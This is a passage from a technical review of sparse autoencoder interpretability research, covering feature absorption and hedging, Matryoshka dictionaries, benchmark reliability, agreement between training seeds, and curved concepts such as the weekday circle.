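| "Short" latent: direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Strengths on another S word | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The negative encoder weight switches the general latent off when "short" is present, and the "short" latent supplies the first-letter direction instead. One latent is active rather than two, so the sparsity penalty falls.

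Chanin and colleagues prove this for a whole range of dictionaries between the two in the table. If δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption), the expected L1 penalty is

*p*(2 − δ) + *q*

where *p* is the probability of "short" and *q* the probability of other S words. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so reconstruction error alone cannot choose between these dictionaries, and the penalty favours complete absorption. The proof allows the "short" latent's direction to grow longer, which exaggerates the saving. With directions of length 1, the saving on "short" is the same 29% as for the "blue square" latent, so absorption still wins.

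Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs features. Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary still support the conclusion, because they rule out the pair without absorption but allow the absorbing pair, whose latents are never active together.

Training produced the same pattern in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the SAE learned an absorbing pair and still recovered the other two features correctly. Perpendicular features aren't in superposition, so absorption doesn't depend on it.

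Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent sometimes activated at 0.22 instead of 1, adding a small correction to the specific latent's contribution. Someone who checks only whether the latent is active would miss this.

### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to name. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by its dot product with a single direction learned from labelled examples.

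They then looked for absorption in three steps:

1. They found the latents that represent each letter by k-sparse probing, which trains a classifier on only *k* latents. If allowing one more latent raised the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03, they treated the letter as split and included that latent.
2. They collected the words that the linear probe classified correctly but on which all of the letter's latents were silent.
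3. They estimated how much removing each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. They counted a case as absorption if the most important latent had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe's direction and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The first step keeps ordinary splitting from counting as absorption.

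Every tested SAE showed some absorption. In Gemma Scope, the rate rose as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents and as L0 fell. Shi and colleagues report averages of up to about 0.35. At low L0, first-letter latents tended to make few false alarms but miss many words, and the reverse was true at high L0. No SAE's best latents matched the probes.

These rates are probably underestimates, since the method ignores partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the information about the letter to a later token. On the other hand, the researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and, as Shi and colleagues note, did not report a false positive rate.

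### What the probe assumes

Using a probe as ground truth assumes that the network represents "starts with S", and that it is not just a category people find convenient. The probe's success on new words shows that a shared direction carries the information, but not that the network uses this direction as a unit. If the researchers had trained a probe for "starts with S, except 'short'", the faulty latent would have looked correct.

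The ablation experiment gives a better reason to prefer the ordinary category, because the model's answer for "short" depended on the shared direction. But the experiment tested one latent, in prompts that asked for the first letter. Few concepts have labels as clear as spelling, so it is hard to tell how common absorption is elsewhere.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used neither probes nor labels. They showed a language model texts that activate a latent, asked it to write similar ones, and measured how often the latent was active on the new texts. They applied this to an SAE with about 1 million latents, excluding latents that were too rare or needed a long context. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts. Bad writing was not the main cause of these failures, since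 human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

The average response rate also fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of SAE. This agrees with the first-letter results, although absorption is only one possible reason for a latent to miss similar text.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

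A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but creates a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call feature hedging. If an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it mixes some of the second feature into the latent for the first.

In one example, a general feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature on another 10%. Both features have strength 1, their directions are perpendicular, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent points along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.10. The best direction is the general feature's plus about 0.3 times the specific feature's, which lowers the error to 0.07. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the specific feature never occurs alone, so the mixed latent is active no more often than a pure one.

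| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Has room for both features | Lacks room for one of them |
| Cause in the loss | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One implies the other, or nearly so | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| General latent | Right direction, but silent on some inputs | Wrong direction |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

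To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should lose some of what a new latent now represents. In one case, an older latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used to link style sheets, lost a component to a new latent for style sheets. Hedging was much more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size tested.

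Whether hedging is an error depends on the network, which, as Shi and colleagues observe, may itself merge correlated features.

### When L0 is too low

A dictionary of the right size can still mix features if too few of its latents may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but at an L0 of 5, all were mixtures.

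At an L0 of 5, the true dictionary had a squared error of 4.88 and the trained one had 2.73. The researchers prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local optimum. Better training would therefore move the SAE away from the true dictionary. Someone comparing SAEs in the usual way, by reconstruction error at a given L0, would also reject the true dictionary.

Mixtures can include negative amounts of features that rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

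Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of it. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers restricted to a few latents worked best near the same point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which the researchers conclude is too low.

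The figure of 200 is uncertain. In one Gemma layer, the average cosine hardly changed over a wide range of L0, and in the earlier first-letter study, the cleanest single latents appeared at an L0 between 25 and 100. There may also be no single correct L0 for a language model, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely.

### Nested dictionaries

The most prominent remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one ordered list of latents as several dictionaries at once, using the loss

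Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

where *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone. In their main experiment, *m* took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the smallest dictionary includes the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On "short", where the activation is (1, 1), an absorbing "starts with S" latent does not fire, which leaves a squared error of 2. A "starts with S" latent without exceptions reconstructs (1, 0), which leaves an error of 1. The full dictionary fits equally well either way, so the smallest dictionary's error favors the latent without exceptions.

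On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each input. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

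Because the smallest dictionary is narrow, training also pushes its latents to hedge, which means mixing in parts of other features. In the example above, tilting the general latent slightly towards "short" would reduce the error below 1. The *Feature Hedging* study therefore gives the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that absorption and hedging partly cancel in the encoder. A moderate reduction in weight improved most scores on Gemma 2 2B, but no single weighting removes both errors for every feature.

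### What the benchmarks show

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types, using a revised absorption measure that detects partial absorption and works at every layer. Absorption grew with dictionary size in all seven types, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. At an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures. Above 200, they were often no better than the other types, so their advantage is clearest at L0 values that *Sparse but Wrong* considers too low.

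Two of those five measures, which test how cleanly removing a few latents removes a concept, now look unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited six SAEBench measures and, as Shi and colleagues report, recommended against using these two. On one of them, a reference dictionary with correct directions and exact strengths ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. The audit did not test the absorption measure.

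Artificial data make it possible to compare an SAE's latents directly with the true features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. No type of SAE matched the features perfectly.

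That test suits the method, because the researchers had arranged 10,880 of the features in hierarchies. But Shi and colleagues report that TopK recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka 0.03% on other artificial data, in which features occurred at a constant rate. A likely reason is that no features were common enough to belong in the smallest dictionary, so its latents had to be mixtures of features.

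### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the network

These results suggest that nesting works well when the features are hierarchical. But, as Shi and colleagues point out, it imposes a hierarchy in advance and doesn't establish that the network uses one. Researchers choose the number and sizes of the nested dictionaries. Training then puts latents first if they help reconstruct many activations, whether or not more specific versions of them exist. The order also doesn't show which specific latents belong under which general one.

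Nesting also does not guarantee that sparse autoencoders learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

The ablation experiment independently supports the repaired latent for first letters, since it showed that the model's answer for "short" depended on the "starts with S" direction. Other general latents in a Matryoshka SAE need a similar test. For instance, Bussmann and colleagues trained one on a small model of children's stories and found a latent for female names that stayed active on "Lily", where an ordinary SAE's latent was inactive. To show that the network also groups Lily with other female names, researchers would have to change that shared direction on "Lily" and see whether the model still continued the story with "she".

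## Disagreement between dictionaries trained from different seeds

Splitting and absorption depend on a dictionary's size and sparsity. Two dictionaries can also disagree when only the seed differs, as with the pair of Pythia SAEs that shared 42% of their latents. Experiments with many more runs help show whether the unmatched latents are missed features, artefacts of one run or different ways of dividing the same activity.

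### Latents that appear in one run of nine

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs with new seeds, on the same data in the same order, and compared all 36 pairs among the nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. As the number of runs grew, the share of latents found in only one run fell more slowly, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

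Agreement was lower still in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP, shared 30% of their latents. In Pythia, agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the dictionary size or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. They take this as a sign that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement, because fewer active latents and longer training make absorption worse but made the seeds agree more.

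Many latents found in only one run looked meaningful and had good description scores, although latents that recurred in more runs scored better on average. So a single SAE probably leaves out latents that a person would want. The scores are weaker evidence that the network uses these latents, because latents from SAEs trained on a random network can also score well.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

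With nine runs, it is hard to say how likely a particular latent is to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated a reappearance probability:

*p* = (number of other SAEs with a latent at a cosine of 0.7 or more) / 95

The average was about 0.75. They call a latent stable if *p* is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Of the latents, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. These shares are approximate, since their comparison across layers gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size.

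Most of the SAEs were trained on 1 billion tokens. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly.

The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling. Among latents with good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

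To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set random groups of latents to zero, removing four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more. This is good evidence that most of what these SAEs capture lies in latents that recur. But the test averages over ordinary text, so a latent that is essential for a rare kind of text would hardly affect the result.

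### Why the two studies give different rates

The 42% from Pythia is the share of latents with a match in one other run, while the 52% from GPT-2 is the share with a match in nearly every other run. The GPT-2 figure comparable to the 42% is the average reappearance probability, about 75%.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia 160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | MLP output | Residual stream |
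| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Rule for a match | Same partner by encoder and by decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 |
| Average share matched in another run | 42% | About 75% |
| Share that rarely or never recurs | 35% (in none of 8 runs) | 10% (in at most 5% of 95 runs) |

Training length can't explain the gap, since the Pythia SAEs were trained for longer but agreed less. Their larger dictionary may explain part of it. The model itself is a less likely cause. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied their own method to Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of one layer, 57% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable.

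The share of latents that match across seeds also depends on the matching rule. A latent's encoder weights depend on which other latents the SAE has. In the absorption example, the "starts with S" latent had a negative encoder weight that kept it off on "short". Two latents can therefore add the same direction to the reconstruction but fail a test that also compares encoders. For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that under 10% of latents passed a decoder test and under 2% passed the stricter test. The matching rule probably made less difference on Pythia 160M, because Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated.

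Match rates vary widely even for a single layer of a single model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders with half as many latents on the same layer of Pythia 70M. With 64 latents active and 1 billion training tokens, 64% of latents had a decoder match in both other runs. Stability rose with longer training. Excluding rarely active latents and those that matched in only one other run, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion.

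With 256 latents active (half the number of dimensions in the residual stream), only 3.4% were stable, and most latents were almost never active. The agreement rate therefore depends on both the model and how the SAEs are trained on it, so a figure like 42% or 75% does not carry over to other SAEs.

### Different directions in the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable latents are alternative ways of dividing a region that every run finds. They measured the size of this region by its effective rank,

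exp(−Σₖ *q*ₖ ln *q*ₖ)

where *q*ₖ is the *k*-th singular value of the matrix of latent directions, divided by the sum of all of them. A set of directions spread evenly over *m* dimensions has an effective rank of *m*. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 500, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable ones.

The unstable latents also occupied a similar region from run to run. The main dimensions of one SAE's unstable latents captured another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as that SAE's own main dimensions did. A classifier trained to identify unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on another.

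An artificial test shows how such a region could cause instability. In the test, 80 features point in generic directions in 32 dimensions, and 20 more lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, all at strength 1. For codes with eight active elements, the uniqueness theorems require a spark above 16. The 80 generic directions meet this condition, with a spark of 33. But any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so adding the other 20 features reduces the spark of the whole dictionary to 3.

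When an activation contains two of the plane features, their sum also lies in the plane. Any two latents in the plane can reconstruct this sum exactly if they lie on either side of it and are less than 180° apart. If all 100 features are equally common, about half of the activations contain two or more plane features and so have this ambiguity.

TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the 20 plane features had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. This confirms that features in a shared plane can be unstable even when the rest of the dictionary is stable.

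However, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the disagreement. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46°, so even three evenly spaced latents would match about three-quarters of all directions in the plane. Twenty latents that stayed in the plane would nearly always have a match, so many of the latents must have pointed partly out of the plane. The subspaces that these latents covered in different runs still overlapped more than expected by chance.

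The data still contained information about the original directions. About a third of the activations include exactly one plane feature. The researchers took examples with one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of the other latents, and sorted what remained into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own latents were. But putting these new directions into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve the reconstruction. The true features could therefore be found, at least by someone who knew how many there were, but the TopK loss apparently did little to favour them.

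It is uncertain how far this applies to GPT-2. A region of about 500 dimensions out of 768 is very different from a plane, and knowing that a latent lies mostly within it barely narrows down its direction. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that this mechanism causes every unstable latent.

### Which latents recur

Lim and colleagues found that latents with closer neighbours were more likely to recur across seeds. They measured closeness as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected the opposite, because latents with close neighbours should recur less often if instability came mainly from many interchangeable directions packed into a small region.

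They also checked whether crowded latents were just matching a neighbour of their true counterpart. Matched latents in different runs were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Latents whose decoder directions match therefore usually behave alike too, at least in these SAEs.

Crowding and five other measurements from a single run predicted quite well which latents would recur. A classifier that used all six ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 82% for crowding alone and 61% for activity frequency alone. On Pythia 160M, a classifier trained on Pythia 70M did nearly as well as one trained on Pythia 160M's own labels. This could spare researchers a second run when they only want to know which latents to treat with caution.

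Frequency was a weak predictor in that study, but Song and colleagues found a clear trend in a TopK SAE on Pythia 160M. They paired the latents of two runs and sorted the pairs by how often both latents were active. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common.

Their artificial data suggest a reason for this. They divided 800 features into ten groups, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents a group received was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.34, so a group twice as common as another got about 2.5 times as many latents. Rare groups had far fewer latents than features, so different runs could cover different features. In that case the unmatched latents represent real features that the other run missed.

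### TopK, L1 and a reversed ranking

The type of SAE strongly affects agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 latents. One of these types, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
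| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At a similar L0, L1 SAEs were far more stable than TopK SAEs but reconstructed the activations less well. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain their stability, because the L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 had more stable latents than the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32, even though the two explained almost the same variance. A possible reason is that two equally accurate codes with *k* active latents have the same TopK loss, while the L1 penalty is lower for the one with the smaller total activation.

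Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. On Pythia 160M, their agreement score was 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.47 for L1 SAEs, the lowest of the seven types they tested. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for L1.

Part of the conflict probably comes from dead latents, which are never active. Song and colleagues average the cosine over every pair of latents, and their L1 SAEs had many dead or nearly dead ones. These latents get little or no training signal, so their directions need not match across seeds, which lowers the average. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, report that Paulo and Belrose themselves proposed this explanation in the public discussion of their paper.

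Song and colleagues also chose the setting with the highest agreement for each SAE type. For TopK on Pythia, this was the sparsest setting they tried, with 20 active latents. The table above shows that sparser TopK SAEs are more stable. A fair comparison would apply both measures to the same SAEs and leave out dead latents.

### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between seeds alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Their proposed score, PW-MCC, is the average absolute cosine between latents under the best one-to-one pairing. They say two or three runs are enough to estimate it.

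The score corresponds reasonably well to similarity in meaning. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, giving an average of 8.3 out of 10 to pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 to the least similar pairs. But different distributions of agreement can produce the same average score. A score of 0.82 could mean that every latent has a fairly good match, or that four-fifths have a nearly perfect one and the rest have none.

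The case for a standard is strongest for SAEs that many people reuse. Researchers describe the latents of public SAEs, steer models with them and build circuits from them, and this work loses value if it depends on an arbitrary seed. Paulo and Belrose view an SAE as just a useful way of dividing activations. Song and colleagues reply that a division is more useful if it is stable, which is fair, though they thereby accept that SAEs should be judged by their usefulness.

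They also propose using agreement to choose how many latents should be active, because activating more latents always lowers reconstruction error. In their artificial data, TopK SAEs came closest to the true dictionary when *k* equalled the true number of active features. This method is riskier in a language model. On GPT-2, stability rose steadily as *k* fell from 80 to 32, so choosing by stability would select the sparsest SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on L0 suggests that very sparse SAEs learn mixtures of features, and different runs could learn the same mixtures.

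Song and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent dictionary can still describe the network wrongly. They also warn that researchers who prefer consistent latents could overlook rare features, such as those for minority groups or for languages with little training text.

### Attempts to make runs agree

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of their runs, removed near-duplicates, and selected the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, an SAE built from these latents reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents. It was also slightly more accurate at predicting properties of text from a single latent (0.673 compared with 0.656).

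During that further training, some latents moved towards directions that were less likely to reappear. This suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction and are not pure noise. The method also requires several training runs for each finished SAE.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead change how a single SAE trains. They noticed that many latents in ordinary SAEs have an encoder and a decoder that are almost perpendicular, and that such latents tend to be uninterpretable and to have no match in other runs. Their method makes the dot product of every latent's encoder row **e** and decoder direction **d** exactly 1, by computing

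**e** = **a** + ((1 − **a** · **d**) / ‖**d**‖²) **d**

where **a** is a vector that training can adjust freely. A latent that met an activation exactly along its own direction would then reconstruct it at full strength, setting aside the constant terms. On Gemma 2 2B, different runs agreed more throughout training. The method also reduced dead latents to almost none and improved reconstruction, which makes it one of the few remedies without an obvious cost. The tests cover only two small models.

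*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia 70M, this raised the share of live latents that passed the strict matching test from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 with 40 active at a time. The number of latents that passed therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600.

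The researchers suspect, but did not test, that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would do much the same. Among latents with valid descriptions, steering the model with a latent succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. This is some evidence that the surviving latents are better than average.

### Agreement that comes from a shared bias

High agreement between seeds is easy to produce without learning anything about the network. A program that ignored the activations and always returned the same list of directions would give perfect agreement. Any method that makes runs more alike could be doing so partly by making the dictionaries depend less on the activations.

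Archetypal SAEs turned out to be a case of this kind. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed them for vision models in *Archetypal SAE*, after finding that small changes to the training data could greatly change an ordinary SAE's dictionary. In an archetypal SAE, each latent's direction must be a weighted average of points from the data. In practice, these points are usually the centres of clusters of activations, and each latent starts at one of them.

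Brzozowski and Chung point out that two runs with the same cluster centres begin with identical dictionaries, so agreement at the end may mean only that training did not move them apart. They tested this on Pythia 160M by giving the archetypal SAEs different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine between a latent and its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.65, compared with about 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In this experiment, the restriction to averages of data points made runs converge more slowly.

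Cosine similarity can also bias the comparison by making unrelated latents look similar. If all the activations share a large common component, latents near the data all point roughly the same way. The cluster centres for Pythia had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, which fell to 0.002 after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation.

On Gemma 2 2B, Wang and colleagues found that the earliest latents of ordered SAEs agreed more between seeds than those of comparable Matryoshka SAEs, but the later latents and the dictionary as a whole agreed less. On Pythia 70M, they also trained pairs of ordered SAEs with the same seed on two different collections of text. The average cosine similarity between paired latents was about 0.8. They think the later latents had barely moved from their common starting point. If so, much of this agreement came from the shared seed.

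The same problem can affect public SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. They think the good results of an earlier study, which matched latents between neighbouring layers of that collection, probably depended on the shared seed.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all varied the starting weights of their SAEs but trained them on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes matches easier to find, so fully independent runs may agree less than the published rates suggest.

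Some bias is unavoidable, since requiring sparsity already favors some dictionaries over others. Agreement between runs is more informative when they start far apart and converge during training, when reconstruction does not get worse, and when the number of live latents stays the same. Ordinary TopK SAEs meet the first condition in Brzozowski and Chung's experiment, and aligned training does well on all three.

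Two latents with similar directions may not do the same thing in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes testing this by removing each latent of a matched pair and comparing the effects on the network's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the share of pairs with high cosine similarity.

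## Concepts that take up several dimensions

Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that do not recur across seeds lie in subspaces that do. We should expect this if some features occupy a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction. Different runs could then correctly describe the same feature with different latents.

The days of the week are the best-known example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) grouped SAE latents by cosine similarity and looked at what each group reconstructed on its own. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days in calendar order around a circle, and another did the same for the months.

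A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might. The two coordinates of a point on a circle don't vary independently, because a point at the far right has to be at middle height.

To test whether models use the circle, the researchers asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 questions correctly, so a clear shape alone is weak evidence that a model calculates with it.

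### Many dictionaries for one circle

Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on zero. Any two non-parallel axes can describe every point, but some of the coordinates are negative. An SAE with non-negative strengths needs at least three latents. If they are evenly spaced, the two on either side of a point reconstruct it exactly.

| Latents around the circle | Reconstruction error | Average L1 cost |
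|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0 | 1.01 |

More latents slightly lower the L1 norm of the code, so an L1 penalty favours many local latents over a few axes. Rotating all the latents together by any angle changes neither column, so there are infinitely many equally good dictionaries of each size. These dictionaries are different SAEs, because the only exact symmetries of an SAE, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes, are reordering its latents and rescaling them by positive numbers.

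Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, confirmed that the loss of trained SAEs keeps falling slowly as they use more latents to cover a circle. SAEs could therefore waste most of their dictionary on covering such features more finely. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the other latents went to a single common feature.

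But the effect largely disappeared when the feature's strength varied as well as its position. The SAEs then stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Engels and colleagues had found that strength does vary in GPT-2, where the weekday circle is a slice through a cone. Michaud and colleagues also found that few live latents in Gemma Scope have a nearly parallel neighbour. This is evidence against very dense coverage but not against coarse coverage, because if ten latents are evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine similarity between neighbours is only 0.81. Curved features may therefore cause some feature splitting, but probably not unlimited splitting.

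### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to such features. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. In their model, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is the sum

*x* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ)

over the few concepts present, where *m*ᵢ is a position on the manifold of concept *i* and *f*ᵢ places that position in activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis again. They offer the model as a working assumption, not as a claim about real networks.

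A manifold can take up more dimensions than there are ways to move along it. There is only one way to move along a circle or a helix, but the circle takes up two dimensions and the helix three. An SAE has three ways to represent a manifold that takes up *r* dimensions.

| | Capture | Shattering | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents used for the manifold | About *r* | Many more than *r* | Many more than *r* |
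| Latents active at one point | The same group everywhere | One or a few local latents | A group that changes gradually along the manifold |
| Activity of the latents | Together | Mutually exclusive | Some pairs together, others exclusive |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which each latent covers only part of the manifold. All three can give a low reconstruction error.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that if *r* latents exactly span the manifold's subspace, the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2*r* − 1), and the reconstruction error is at most λ, then an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times λ.

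For a circle, the theorem requires a coherence below ⅓. Any three latents in a plane have a coherence of at least 0.5, so this condition rules out every dictionary with a third latent in the circle's plane, including every tiling. The theorem therefore shows that a good sparse code will use a suitable small group if the dictionary contains one and no competing latents, but not that training will produce such a group. It also relies on orthogonal matching pursuit, which allows negative strengths, instead of an SAE's own encoder.

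To see what training does produce, the researchers built artificial activations from 48 shapes in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which 3 to 25 were active at a time, then measured how well a few latents could rebuild each shape's contribution.

Capture peaked at about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, several redundant latents covered each region. Capture can't have been complete even at the peak, because the shapes take up 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four of them at once would need about ten active latents.

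### Curved concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then examined nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. They trained five types of SAE and, for the main experiments, used only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Adding latents continued to improve the reconstruction of a concept well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the concept took up. The researchers conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds.

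For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit, each active on one year in ten, and others for the decade, so the latents are not all local patches of one long curve. The final digit could be a separate feature, in which case some of the apparent dilution is a correct division.

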